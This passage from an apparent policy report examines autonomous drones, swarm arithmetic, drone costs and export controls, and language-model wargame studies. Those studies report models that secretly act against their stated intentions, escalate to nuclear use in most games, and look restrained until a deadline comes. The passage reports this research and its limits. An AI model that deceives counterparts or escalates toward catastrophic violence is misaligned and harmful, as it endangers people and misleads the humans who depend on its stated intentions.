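A follower in frontier AI needs data centres to use what it copies, but an autonomous weapon needs very little compute. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes a Russian drone carrying a Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer made by Nvidia, that could perform 67 trillion operations a second. Nvidia rates the H100 at nearly 4,000 trillion on a similar measure. A million Jetson Orins would therefore equal about 17,000 H100s, less than 0.1 percent of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A country can be far behind in compute and still have enough for a large fleet of autonomous drones, if it can build the drones and knows how to use them.

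### From piloted drones to autonomous weapons

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, steers it into the target by watching video from its camera. The signal travels by radio or through a thin glass fibre that unwinds behind the drone and cannot be jammed. A basic Shahed, the Iranian-designed one-way drone that Russia now builds itself, has no pilot. It flies like a slow cruise missile to coordinates that someone entered before launch, and does not choose its own target.

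Most of the AI on the battlefield falls between manual piloting and full autonomy. A person marks a target on a screen, and software then steers the drone through the last several hundred metres, which Litnarovych (2026) calls the terminal phase. The drone can still hit the target if jamming cuts its link to the operator during the approach. The Decoder, citing the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian software now recognises targets in combat from about a kilometre away, up from 300 metres.

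With a fully autonomous weapon, a person chooses only the area to search. Such weapons don't require AI. Israel's Harpy, which is more than 30 years old, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives onto it. AI lets a weapon recognise targets that emit no signal, such as a parked lorry.

Ukraine's forces mostly use terminal guidance. A programmer in its National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, said they had "task-level autonomy", where software handles single jobs such as tracking a target or locking on to it. Even this level of autonomy was rare until recently. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance.

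Russia has probably gone further. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that the V2U, a small Russian attack drone, is likely to be fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2Us found a computer able to recognise targets, but none of the equipment an operator would need to control the drone. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental system of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators chose the petrol station it was sent to, and software trained to recognise propane tanks then picked the target there. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby.

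Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war, and TechRadar noted that the V2U's abilities lacked independent confirmation. Outsiders can also easily mistake human piloting for autonomy. Russian reports said the Lancet, an older attack drone, had hit fast naval drones autonomously, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the video looked human-controlled.

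### What makes a weapon spread

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that how quickly a weapon spreads depends on its financial intensity and on how much a force must change its organisation to use the weapon well. Financial intensity is the money a force must spend to acquire the weapon, which is lower if civilian industry already makes the parts. Horowitz judges a force's ability to change by how much it experiments, how broadly it defines its purpose, and how old it is, since older organisations contain more people with a stake in the existing methods.

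A cheap weapon that suits existing ways of fighting spreads quickly. An expensive weapon that is easy to absorb spreads to rich states. If a weapon is expensive and also requires a different kind of force, as aircraft carriers did, only a few states acquire it, and the first to master it stays ahead for longer. Horowitz used suicide bombing as an example of a method that is cheap but disruptive to adopt. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in Spain did not adopt it, while many younger groups did.

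Russia's experience with drones follows the same pattern. CSIS describes how volunteers and private drone schools tested new drones and taught soldiers to fly them while the army's own training lagged behind. In August 2024 the Defence Ministry set up a centre called Rubicon, which absorbed some of the best volunteer units and sent their instructors along the front. The following year the ministry created a separate branch for unmanned systems. Younger organisations adopted the technology first, as Horowitz would expect, but the large, established military took it over after only two or three years of war.

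On-board targeting makes a drone easier to use. Software flies the last stretch, so a tired, frightened or badly trained pilot is less likely to miss. But the force then needs people who can retrain the software whenever the enemy changes its camouflage or decoys.

### Three classes of weapon

A basic FPV drone costs about $500 in Ukraine, and adding a Jetson Orin computer for AI guidance costs several hundred dollars more. The computer can still lower the total cost of hitting a target. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS says that AI guidance often makes one or two drones enough for a target that would otherwise take eight or nine. Eight or nine basic drones cost $4,000 to $4,500, while one or two drones with a $300 computer each cost $800 to $1,600. The saving would be smaller against an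 enemy that had learned to fool the software.

A Shahed-type drone costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000 and can fly more than a thousand kilometres. Launching one takes little skill, but using many of them well takes good target intelligence and routes that avoid air defences. The United States has copied the Iranian design in a drone called LUCAS, which costs about $35,000.

Uncrewed combat aircraft are reusable, carry missiles or bombs, and need runways, mechanics and secure communications. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 costs about $5 million, and the jets the US Air Force is developing to fly beside its fighters are expected to cost $25 million to $30 million each. Even Russia, a major arms exporter, has struggled with this class. Its Orion drone entered service, but Ukraine has repeatedly shot Orions down, and CSIS found no sign of advanced on-board AI in the wreckage. Grom, a larger aircraft meant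 to direct a group of smaller drones, was still in development in 2024. By August 2025, observers expected Kronshtadt, the company that developed both, to go bankrupt.

| Class | Approximate unit cost | Main demands on the user | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone with on-board targeting | Under $1,000 | Trained crews, frequent software updates | Mainly Russia and Ukraine so far, but the parts are on general sale |
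| Long-range one-way drone | $20,000 to $50,000 | Target intelligence, route planning, launches in large numbers | Iran, Russia, Ukraine, the United States, the Houthis in Yemen |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | $5 million to $30 million | Airfields, maintenance, secure links, protection from air defences | A few makers, and more than 30 buyers of the TB2 alone |

Horowitz's theory suggests that the small drones will spread fastest and that the uncrewed jets will stay with a few states. The TB2 is an intermediate case, because many countries that could not have designed it have been able to buy it.

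### Who makes the most drones

Ukraine claims by far the highest output. In July, Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026) reported the president's figure of 10 million and his aim of doubling it. Independent analysts put the total at about 4 million in 2025 and expect 5 or 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*. The official figure may be what factories could make with enough money. Deliveries to the defense ministry's purchasing agency rose almost 3.7-fold, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). Although the title calls this production, army units and charities also buy drones, so the agency's deliveries can grow much faster than output.

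| Country | Drones per year | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 5 to 6 million in 2026 | Independent analysts; the government claims 10 million |
| Russia | 1.2 to 1.8 million | Ukrainian intelligence |
| China | About 2 million | A common estimate; nearly all are civilian |
| United States | About 30,000 small attack drones in a first round of orders | Pentagon purchasing plan of December 2025 |

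The Russian figure comes from TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque*. The American figure covers only the Drone Dominance programme, which plans to pay about $5,000 per drone at first and $2,300 later. Ukraine makes 30,000 drones in about two days. Drone Dominance has ordered 1,320 strike drones from a Ukrainian company, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

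These totals mix toys, quadcopters and long-range weapons, so they are a poor measure of military strength. They do show that a country with an economy less than a hundredth the size of America's can outproduce it in an important weapon, at least while the United States has no pressing need for so many. China could probably outproduce both if it used its civilian factories to make weapons.

### The price of shooting one down

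A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much as a $35,000 Shahed-type drone. Supply limits defenders even more than cost does. The United States made about 600 of the latest Patriot missiles in 2025, while Russia could launch that many drones in a single night.

Ukraine responded by building cheaper interceptors, which are small, fast drones that cost about $2,500 and ram the attacker or explode beside it. Even if only one in four succeeds, the defender spends $10,000 to destroy a drone worth $35,000. Human pilots flew the first ones in 2025. JL (2026), citing a New York Times report, counts dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November and June. Russia has since introduced faster, jet-powered drones, and Ukraine has developed faster interceptors to catch them, according to The Strategist.

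Comparing the price of a missile with the price of a drone leaves out the value of the drone's target. It makes sense to fire a $4 million missile at a $35,000 drone if the drone is about to destroy a $100 million power station. Interceptor drones have a short range, so a large country needs crews in many places, while the attacker can concentrate its drones on one city. Most of those crews will have nothing to shoot at on a given night.

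Autonomy raises the defender's costs because it removes the cheapest defence, jamming. A jammer costs little to run and can bring down one piloted drone after another, but an autonomous drone has no control link to jam. Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* points out that soldiers have to shoot the V2U down or hide from it. The defender then needs a bullet, net or interceptor for each drone, and the side that produces more has the advantage.

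### Who has gained so far

Ukraine offers the best evidence that drones help the weaker side. Although it has almost no navy, it used uncrewed boats and missiles to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea. According to TechRadar, its drones have struck targets more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia and hit a warship in dry dock near St Petersburg. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them close to Russian bomber bases and launched them. Distance still limits small drones, as in Boulding's model, but their owner can sometimes carry them most of the way in another vehicle.

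Drones have also made it harder for Russia to use its larger army. A Ukrainian officer told UA.NEWS that Russian assault groups, which once numbered dozens of soldiers, now often have only a few, because drones spot and attack larger groups. But Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in September that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in the use of AI drones (Gwara Media, 2026). Drones have helped Ukraine survive as an independent state, but they have not allowed it to expel a larger enemy that also has drones. Foreign money, weapons and intelligence helped too, and nobody can say how Ukraine would have done with drones alone.

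Iran's drones have a mixed record. Iran sent about 170 towards Israel in April 2024, and the defenders shot down all of them before they reached Israel. Of the more than a thousand it sent in June 2025, almost none got through, while Israeli aircraft bombed Iran at will. Scharre drew a lesson more favourable to cheap drones from Iran's conflict with the United States in 2026, as the section on measuring concentration described. His lesson is compatible with the results against Israel if cheap drones do badly against a small country with dense, well-supplied air defences but better against scattered bases, ports and ships.

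The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, attacked ships in the Red Sea from late 2023 with drones and missiles, mostly of Iranian design. Trade through the Suez Canal fell by about half in early 2024. American warships shot down many of the drones with missiles that cost around $2 million each. In the spring of 2025, the Houthis also destroyed seven American Reaper drones, worth about $30 million each, within six weeks. The Houthis thus made a sea route unsafe for much richer states, but they did not gain control of it, and they relied on Iran for parts and designs.

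Drones helped Ethiopia's government against rebels from the Tigray region. The rebels advanced towards the capital in 2021, and the government bought or borrowed armed drones from Turkey, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. The drones attacked the rebels' long supply lines, and the rebels withdrew in December. Mass recruitment by the government also contributed, so the drones' share of the result is uncertain. Unlike the rebels, the government could buy aircraft openly and use its own airfields.

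Sudan's army had a similar advantage over the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that has fought it since 2023, but the advantage did not last. In May 2025 the group used long-range drones to attack Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital, which had been safe until then. Amnesty International traced Chinese weapons held by the group to the United Arab Emirates, which denies supplying it. Whether drones favour governments or rebels may therefore depend mainly on which side has a foreign sponsor. Most of the drones in these two wars had remote pilots or flew to fixed coordinates, so the wars are only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons.

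### The case against levelling

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that people greatly exaggerate how easily drones spread. Building an advanced weapon requires laboratories, test ranges and experience that civilian industry doesn't provide, and using one requires communications, trained analysts and other support. They studied loitering munitions (drones that circle before attacking), surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, France and Germany had struggled to build or adopt them.

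Grom's failure and Russia's effort to train people both fit this argument well. CSIS concludes that training determines battlefield results more than hardware does. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, a number that a small state or armed group could not match.

But a country that can't build a drone may be able to buy one. Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's Prone to Drone?*, found that armed drones spread much faster after China began to export them around 2011, particularly to non-democracies. Civilian services can also replace some military infrastructure. Ukraine's forces use Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, instead of their own military satellites. This makes them dependent on SpaceX, which can cut off users. Russia lost access to Starlink in early 2026 and had to link its drones to one another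 by radio.

Autonomy removes some of the need for infrastructure. The V2U navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground, so it needs neither satellite navigation nor a radio link. Gilli and Gilli were largely right about the advanced drones they studied, but their argument is weaker for small machines made of commercial parts, which hardly existed as weapons of war when they wrote.

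The second objection is that drones are vulnerable to air defence. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and four co-authors, including Gilli and Gilli, argued that drones take part in an old contest between hiding and finding. An aircraft must avoid detection while it looks for targets, and air defences must find the aircraft without exposing themselves. A side that does this badly suffers heavy losses, whether or not its aircraft have pilots. Calcara and his co-authors found that drones in Libya, Syria and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan were vulnerable to air defence and jamming and worked best with support from other forces. Azerbaijan's success also involved artillery, ground troops and old biplanes that it used to draw Armenian fire. Azerbaijan was also richer than Armenia, so the war is a poor example of drones helping the weaker side.

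Events in Ukraine have supported part of this. The TB2 destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion, then largely disappeared from the front once Russia had organised its air defences. Small drones have remained in use because they fly low and are hard to see on radar, and because an army can lose thousands in a week and carry on. *Drones Have Boots* (Dominika Kunertova, 2023) argues that small drones change war mainly by working closely with soldiers on the ground.

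Much of the disagreement is about how much drones would have to help weak states to count as levelling the field. Calcara and co-authors show that drones do not let a weak army win by itself, but a weak state may need much less than that. If it can use drones to make an invasion slow and expensive enough, a stronger neighbour may decide not to invade, even though it would probably win.

### Chinese motors and American chips

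A state that assembles its own drones may still depend on foreign parts. Ukrainian factories built 96 percent of the drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, according to Breaking Defense, but many contained Chinese motors, batteries or cameras. China makes about 90 percent of the strong permanent magnets used in electric motors.

This may give China a way to control many other countries' drone forces. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone. If China did the same to Ukraine, its drone production would probably drop sharply until other suppliers could replace the missing parts. A small country with a hundred thousand drones could still be unable to sustain a long war that China opposed.

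The electronics that make a drone intelligent mostly come from outside China. CSIS examined a Ukrainian database of parts from captured Russian drones and identified 705 that could support AI. American companies made 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. China's share of the 705 was below 9 percent. Ukraine's government says that about 60 percent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China, but most of the chips shipped that way are not Chinese.

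The United States has not been able to use its position in these chips to control who gets them. Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile with markings that dated it to March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports. Nvidia told reporters that it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track each one through resellers. Export controls work better on data-centre chips, because an AI developer needs so many of them at once, whereas a few hundred Jetsons would fit in a suitcase. China may have more control over the supply of motors and batteries, at least to countries that need millions of them.

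### Better software

Large powers might also regain an advantage through software. A developer with a great deal of compute could train a model on millions of real and simulated battles, then compress it to fit on a small chip. But the chip limits how capable the model can be. A drone cannot carry the computer, battery and cooling that a large model needs, and enemy jamming prevents it from using a larger model in a data centre.

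A modest model is enough for simple tasks. The Decoder reports that Ukraine's ZIR guidance module, which is about the size of a bar of soap, was trained on publicly available data. According to CSIS, Russia adapts Western and Chinese open-weight models instead of trying to train leading models itself. The guidance system on Russia's Lancet drone seems to use the same software as its maker's civilian drones, which inspect pipelines and power lines for faults.

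A model trained to recognise tanks in the open may fail once crews cover them in cages and netting. Retraining it requires new images, and war is the best source of them. Ukraine has years of combat video that no other Western-aligned country possesses, and Britain has signed an agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data for its own drones. A middle-sized country at war therefore has an advantage in training data over a superpower at peace, though it may choose or need to trade that advantage away for money and weapons.

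A bigger data centre adds little to a single drone looking for a lorry. Large amounts of compute should matter most where many weapons have to work together against an enemy that is also coordinating many weapons, which the section on swarms and fleets of AI agents covers.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. The 2021 review conference ended without progress, and The Japan Times (2021) listed Japan and the United States among the countries that had obstructed it.

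According to a United Nations transcript, an expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work on what an agreement might contain. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that the next review conference open negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted such rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

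The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Members will spend two years working out an international instrument, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose a weaker word than "negotiate" because some delegations objected to that term. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against such weapons, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had agreed only to keep talking.

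A binding treaty could either concentrate or disperse power. The UN human rights office has warned that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals will get weapons that target people more and more easily, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A treaty that stopped governments from making and selling these weapons would slow that spread, though it could do little about ordinary drones and small computers that anyone can buy. Inspectors would also struggle to tell autonomous drones from piloted ones that look the same.

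Countries that want binding rules could instead write a treaty outside the convention, where nobody has a veto. Countries did this for landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw from the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack and were no longer willing to give up a weapon that Russia had kept. They would face a similar choice over autonomous drones, and would probably be even more reluctant to give them up, since a cheap weapon that needs few soldiers is especially useful to a small state next to a large one.

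## Swarms and fleets of AI agents

A multi-agent system is a group of AI systems or robots that act on their own and affect one another, by cooperating or competing. Examples include a drone swarm and a fleet of software agents searching a network for flaws. Most attack drones in Ukraine, however, operate individually, and most AI models work for one user at a time. If coordination makes many machines more effective than the same number acting separately, it favours whoever can field the most.

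### How a swarm divides its work

In a swarm, drones exchange information and adjust to one another without a person steering each one. Each drone searches a different area and reports what it finds, and software then assigns the targets. In one common method, every drone bids for a target based on its distance and remaining battery, and the best-placed drone is assigned to it. The drones can also attack from several sides at once, and a surviving drone can check what they destroyed.

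Suppose ten drones attack ten parked lorries, and each drone always destroys the lorry it attacks. If every drone picks a lorry at random, some will pick the same one, and they destroy only 6.5 lorries on average. If they coordinate so that each attacks a different lorry, they destroy all ten.

When drones sometimes miss, it helps to check the result of each strike before the next. Ten drones that each hit half the time, sent in pairs against five lorries, destroy 3.75 on average. If they attack one after another and skip any lorry already burning, the average rises to 4.4, but the slower attack gives the defenders more time to shoot.

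This coordination depends on radio. If every drone had a direct link to every other, 10 drones would need 45 links and 1,000 would need almost 500,000. Designers therefore link each drone only to its neighbours, or relay messages through a few larger aircraft, which an enemy can shoot down. Drones that can find targets alone can still attack when jammed, but they can't divide the targets among themselves, so the ten drones would again hit only 6.5 lorries on average. Planners can reduce this overlap by giving each drone its own sector before launch. Each drone's small computer must also recognise targets, navigate, avoid neighbouring drones and follow a plan that changes whenever the swarm loses a drone.

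Launching also limits the size of a swarm. If a crew launches one quadcopter every 30 seconds and each has enough battery for 20 minutes, the crew can keep at most 40 in the air. A swarm of 1,000 would need 25 such crews, or vehicles with racks that launch many drones at once.

### Many drones, few swarms

A group of drones is not a swarm if losing one would not change what the others do. By this definition, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases was not a swarm attack, because each of the 117 drones had its own pilot, according to President Zelensky. Nor was Russia's launch of about 810 drones and decoys into Ukraine on one night in September 2025, because most of them flew preprogrammed routes. Light shows have put more than 10,000 drones in the air at once, but these were not swarms either, because all the drones followed a script.

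The best documented combat use of drone swarms is small in scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than a hundred times. A typical mission used three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. Soldiers chose the target area and approved the attack, and the drones worked out when each would strike. The mission took three people instead of nine, which may matter more to a country short of soldiers than any tactical gain. Swarmer had tested up to 25 drones together.

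Ukrainian specialists have also reported that V2Us, the Russian drones that choose their own targets, sometimes fly in small groups. The drones have coloured marks on their wings, perhaps so that they can recognise one another by camera. If so, they can coordinate in a simple way that jamming cannot disrupt.

Demonstrations have involved larger swarms. In 2016 the US military released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets, and they flew in formation without individual pilots. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. Such tests show that software can keep many drones organised when nobody is shooting at them or jamming them. Armies and companies also publicise their successes more readily than their failures, so claims about how well large swarms would fight are still mostly forecasts.

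### Saturation

Large numbers help most when they overwhelm a defence that can stop only so many attackers at a time. Suppose the guns around a bridge can shoot down 20 drones between detecting an attack and its arrival. If 25 drones arrive together, 5 get through. If 50 arrive together, 30 get through, so doubling the attack multiplies the number that get through by six. But if the 50 arrive in batches of 15 and the crews have time to reload between batches, none get through. As with Lanchester's square law, the extra benefit of numbers depends on many machines acting at once.

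On the September night when Russia sent 810 drones and decoys, Ukraine's air force said it stopped 747 of them, or 92 percent. Dozens got through, but the attack did not overwhelm the defences as a whole because it was spread across a large country and over many hours.

Some weapons work better the more closely the attackers fly together. In its own demonstration in August 2025, the American company Epirus disabled 49 quadcopters with a single pulse from a high-power microwave weapon. Such weapons have a short range, but the pulse damages a drone's electronics, so it can also work against autonomous drones that have no radio link to jam. Packing twice as many drones into the same airspace gives the weapon twice as many to hit, which cancels the square-law advantage. The swarm can spread out to avoid this, but then it is harder for the drones to arrive all at once.

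Defenders can disperse too. A swarm that overwhelms the defences of one large fuel depot destroys all the fuel there. If the owner has divided the fuel equally among 50 small depots, the same attack on one depot destroys 2 percent of it.

### Attackers first, defenders later

Both sides can build more drones, so the lasting effect depends on what happens when both fleets grow. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) studied this with contest models like those of Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas. They found that growing investment by both sides often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

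The simplest case is a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border, and the defender doesn't know which. Suppose at most 100 soldiers can fight at one point without getting in one another's way, and each defender there stops two attackers. The defender spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates on as few points as possible.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
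|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 0 |

With 200 soldiers, for instance, the attacker sends 100 to each of two points. The 20 defenders at each point stop 40 of them, so 60 get through at each. The two sides are equal in every row, but the result changes with their size because a small army leaves gaps that a larger one would fill.

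Software flaws follow the same pattern. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random, the attacker will on average have 9 that the defender has not found and fixed. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 usable flaws. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws. In practice, defenders would have to find flaws faster than their own programmers create them.

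Missile attacks on a ship seem to favour the attacker at every scale. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and 70 percent of interceptors hit, 3 missiles out of 10 get past, or 30 out of 100. A ship that can survive five hits survives the first attack but not the second, even though the ratio of missiles to interceptors is the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever launch enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

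Defensive drones might do better because they can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and attack several enemies in turn. A large enough group might leave no gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growing swarms to favour attackers at first, and think it plausible but far from certain that defenders would gain later. They add that their analysis matters less if guns or area weapons do most of the defending.

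Weapons that favour the attacker in a single engagement can still help a state defend its territory. Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones could strengthen Taiwan against a Chinese invasion by causing losses and complicating supply. Taiwan's drones would be attacking Chinese ships, so the phase in which swarms overwhelm ships' defences would favour the smaller state. Cogan and Panda say this depends on Taiwan producing enough cheap drones and adapting as fast as China does. If China's output grew much faster, it could use its own swarms to attack Taiwan's launch sites.

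A defender that doesn't invest also never reaches the later phase. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this caveat to companies with weak cybersecurity. If attackers buy better tools and such a company buys nothing, the attackers gain. In other fields, defence may be harder however much both sides spend. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of a very capable protein-predicting model that may be unable to find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one.

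### Software agents and the chips they need

A software agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. If one H100-equivalent could run ten agents at once, a company with a million H100-equivalents could run ten million. Ten is only an illustration, and the actual number depends on the size of the model and how fast the agents have to work.

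The number of AI agents a country could run depends on its chips. The United States has 72 percent of the world's compute and China has 10 percent, so the United States could run about seven agents for every one in China if both countries used all their chips for agents and their models were equally efficient. If Chinese models needed only a third as much compute for the same work, the ratio would fall to 2.4 to one. Drone fleets need little compute, so they may be distributed differently.

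The value of extra agents depends on how easily they can divide the work. Suppose a tenth of a research project consists of steps that must follow one another, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, and agents can share the rest perfectly. A hundred agents would finish the project 9.2 times as fast as one agent, and 700 agents 9.9 times as fast. In a race to finish that project, the larger fleet would take only about 7 percent less time than the smaller one, though it could instead run seven separate projects at once.

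Searching software for flaws is easier to divide among agents, so a larger fleet helps a great deal. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a rich attacker that finds 90 of 100 flaws can use 81 of them against a poor defender that has found 10. If the poor side attacks and the rich side defends, the attacker can use only one. When rivals grow together, they eventually reach a stage that favours defence, but a rival with far more compute can be strong in attack and defence at the same time. This is one of the clearer ways that concentrated compute could concentrate power between states.

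The arithmetic assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, but copies of one model tend to find and miss the same flaws. If attacker and defender rent the same model, their discoveries overlap and the attacker finds fewer flaws that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise find that overlap favours the defender. A developer that keeps its best model to itself avoids this overlap, because it can find flaws that no model on the market would find.

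Small actors can still take part in this competition. A criminal group can rent agents, or run an open-weight model on a few dozen chips, and a few hundred agents may be enough to attack a hospital with outdated software. They would be far less useful against a state or company that runs a million agents to defend its network.

### Experiments with rival agents

Researchers have also made language-model agents compete with one another. Typically, a program describes a situation to each model in words and lists the permitted actions. Each model chooses an action, and the program works out the consequences before starting the next round. So far, whether one agent comes to dominate has depended heavily on the rules the researchers wrote.

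In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave nine agents some food and land and let them farm, trade, rob or donate. All ran on GPT-3.5, a now outdated model. An agent facing robbery could fight back or submit to the robber in return for protection. In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single ruler. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39 percent of all actions before a ruler emerged to 4 percent afterwards.

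The rules made dominance hard to avoid, so this result is weaker evidence for dominance than it looks. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its subordinates with it. Each submission reduced the number of independent agents by one, and after eight submissions a single ruler was left. Some of the fall in violence also came from the rules, because subordinates could not refuse when their superior robbed them.

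Dai and colleagues used the difference form of the contest formula with k equal to 1, and most agents had similar strength, so individual fights were close to a coin toss. An agent that was stronger by 0.2, a typical difference from the average, won only 55 percent of its fights. The ruler emerged because winners never lost their gains, not because strength was decisive. In one standard run a ruler emerged on day 21. Agents that remembered only the previous day took more than 90 days on average, and sometimes never produced a ruler, because they quickly forgot their defeats and kept fighting.

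In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations for 14 turns. They ran five models from 2023 ten times each in three scenarios, for 150 runs in all. In each run, one model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack.

The nations built up their armed forces with every model and in every scenario, even when no conflict had begun and they could have disarmed. Nuclear attacks were rare in the four models that developers had trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, but made up about 7 percent of actions in GPT-4-Base, which had not had this training. Rivera and colleagues measured escalation but not which nations prevailed, so their results show an arms race but not whether it led to dominance or balance. They called the work a proof of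 concept, and newer models may behave quite differently.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the most detailed recent experiment, used newer models, and every game produced a winner. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention.

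| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

About nine in ten games ended in a knockout, and the final balance between the two sides decided the rest, so a stalemate was impossible under the rules. Alliances were also impossible because there were only two players. The game closest to a stalemate was one that GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns. Neither side went beyond nuclear threats, although one slowly lost territory.

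Despite its nuclear superiority, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline to the other models, which had learned that it rarely escalated. With a deadline approaching and defeat otherwise certain, it escalated sharply and usually won. If deadlines made no difference, a split between wins and losses with and without them as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, and the same is true of Claude's. But there were few games, and Payne concedes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change.

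No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions or surrender. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Human leaders have made concessions in real crises, and none has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial.

Models can also cooperate when the rules let both sides gain. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents in two such games tended to cooperate once their instructions mentioned several rounds, though the results depended on the wording and the model. The difference from Payne's games probably comes more from the rules than from anything the models have in common.

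These experiments are therefore very weak evidence about whether competition between real states will end in dominance or balance. Losing a simulated war has no consequences for the models, and they were trained on many texts about nuclear strategy and great-power rivalry, so they don't independently support the familiar theories they repeat. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a comparison with twenty sets of data on human behaviour, in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests ideas from international relations, such as the effect of the number of great powers, but does not claim that models behave like states.

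The experiments are more relevant to what might happen if governments let AI agents advise them or act for them. GPT-5.2 looked harmless until it faced a deadline, and its opponents kept predicting restraint until it was too late. A government could make the same mistake about a rival's agents, or its own, if it had tested them only without time pressure.

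## Alliances, sabotage and preventive war

The superpowers in Payne's simulated crises had no third country to ally with. Real states that fear a leading state can form alliances against it, sabotage the sources of its strength, or go to war before its lead grows. Mainly states can respond in these ways, so this section is about power between states.

### Why balancing often fails

Political scientists have found several reasons why coalitions to balance against a leading state form late or not at all. If these coalitions formed reliably and early enough, they would stop any state that got too far ahead, and no lead would last.

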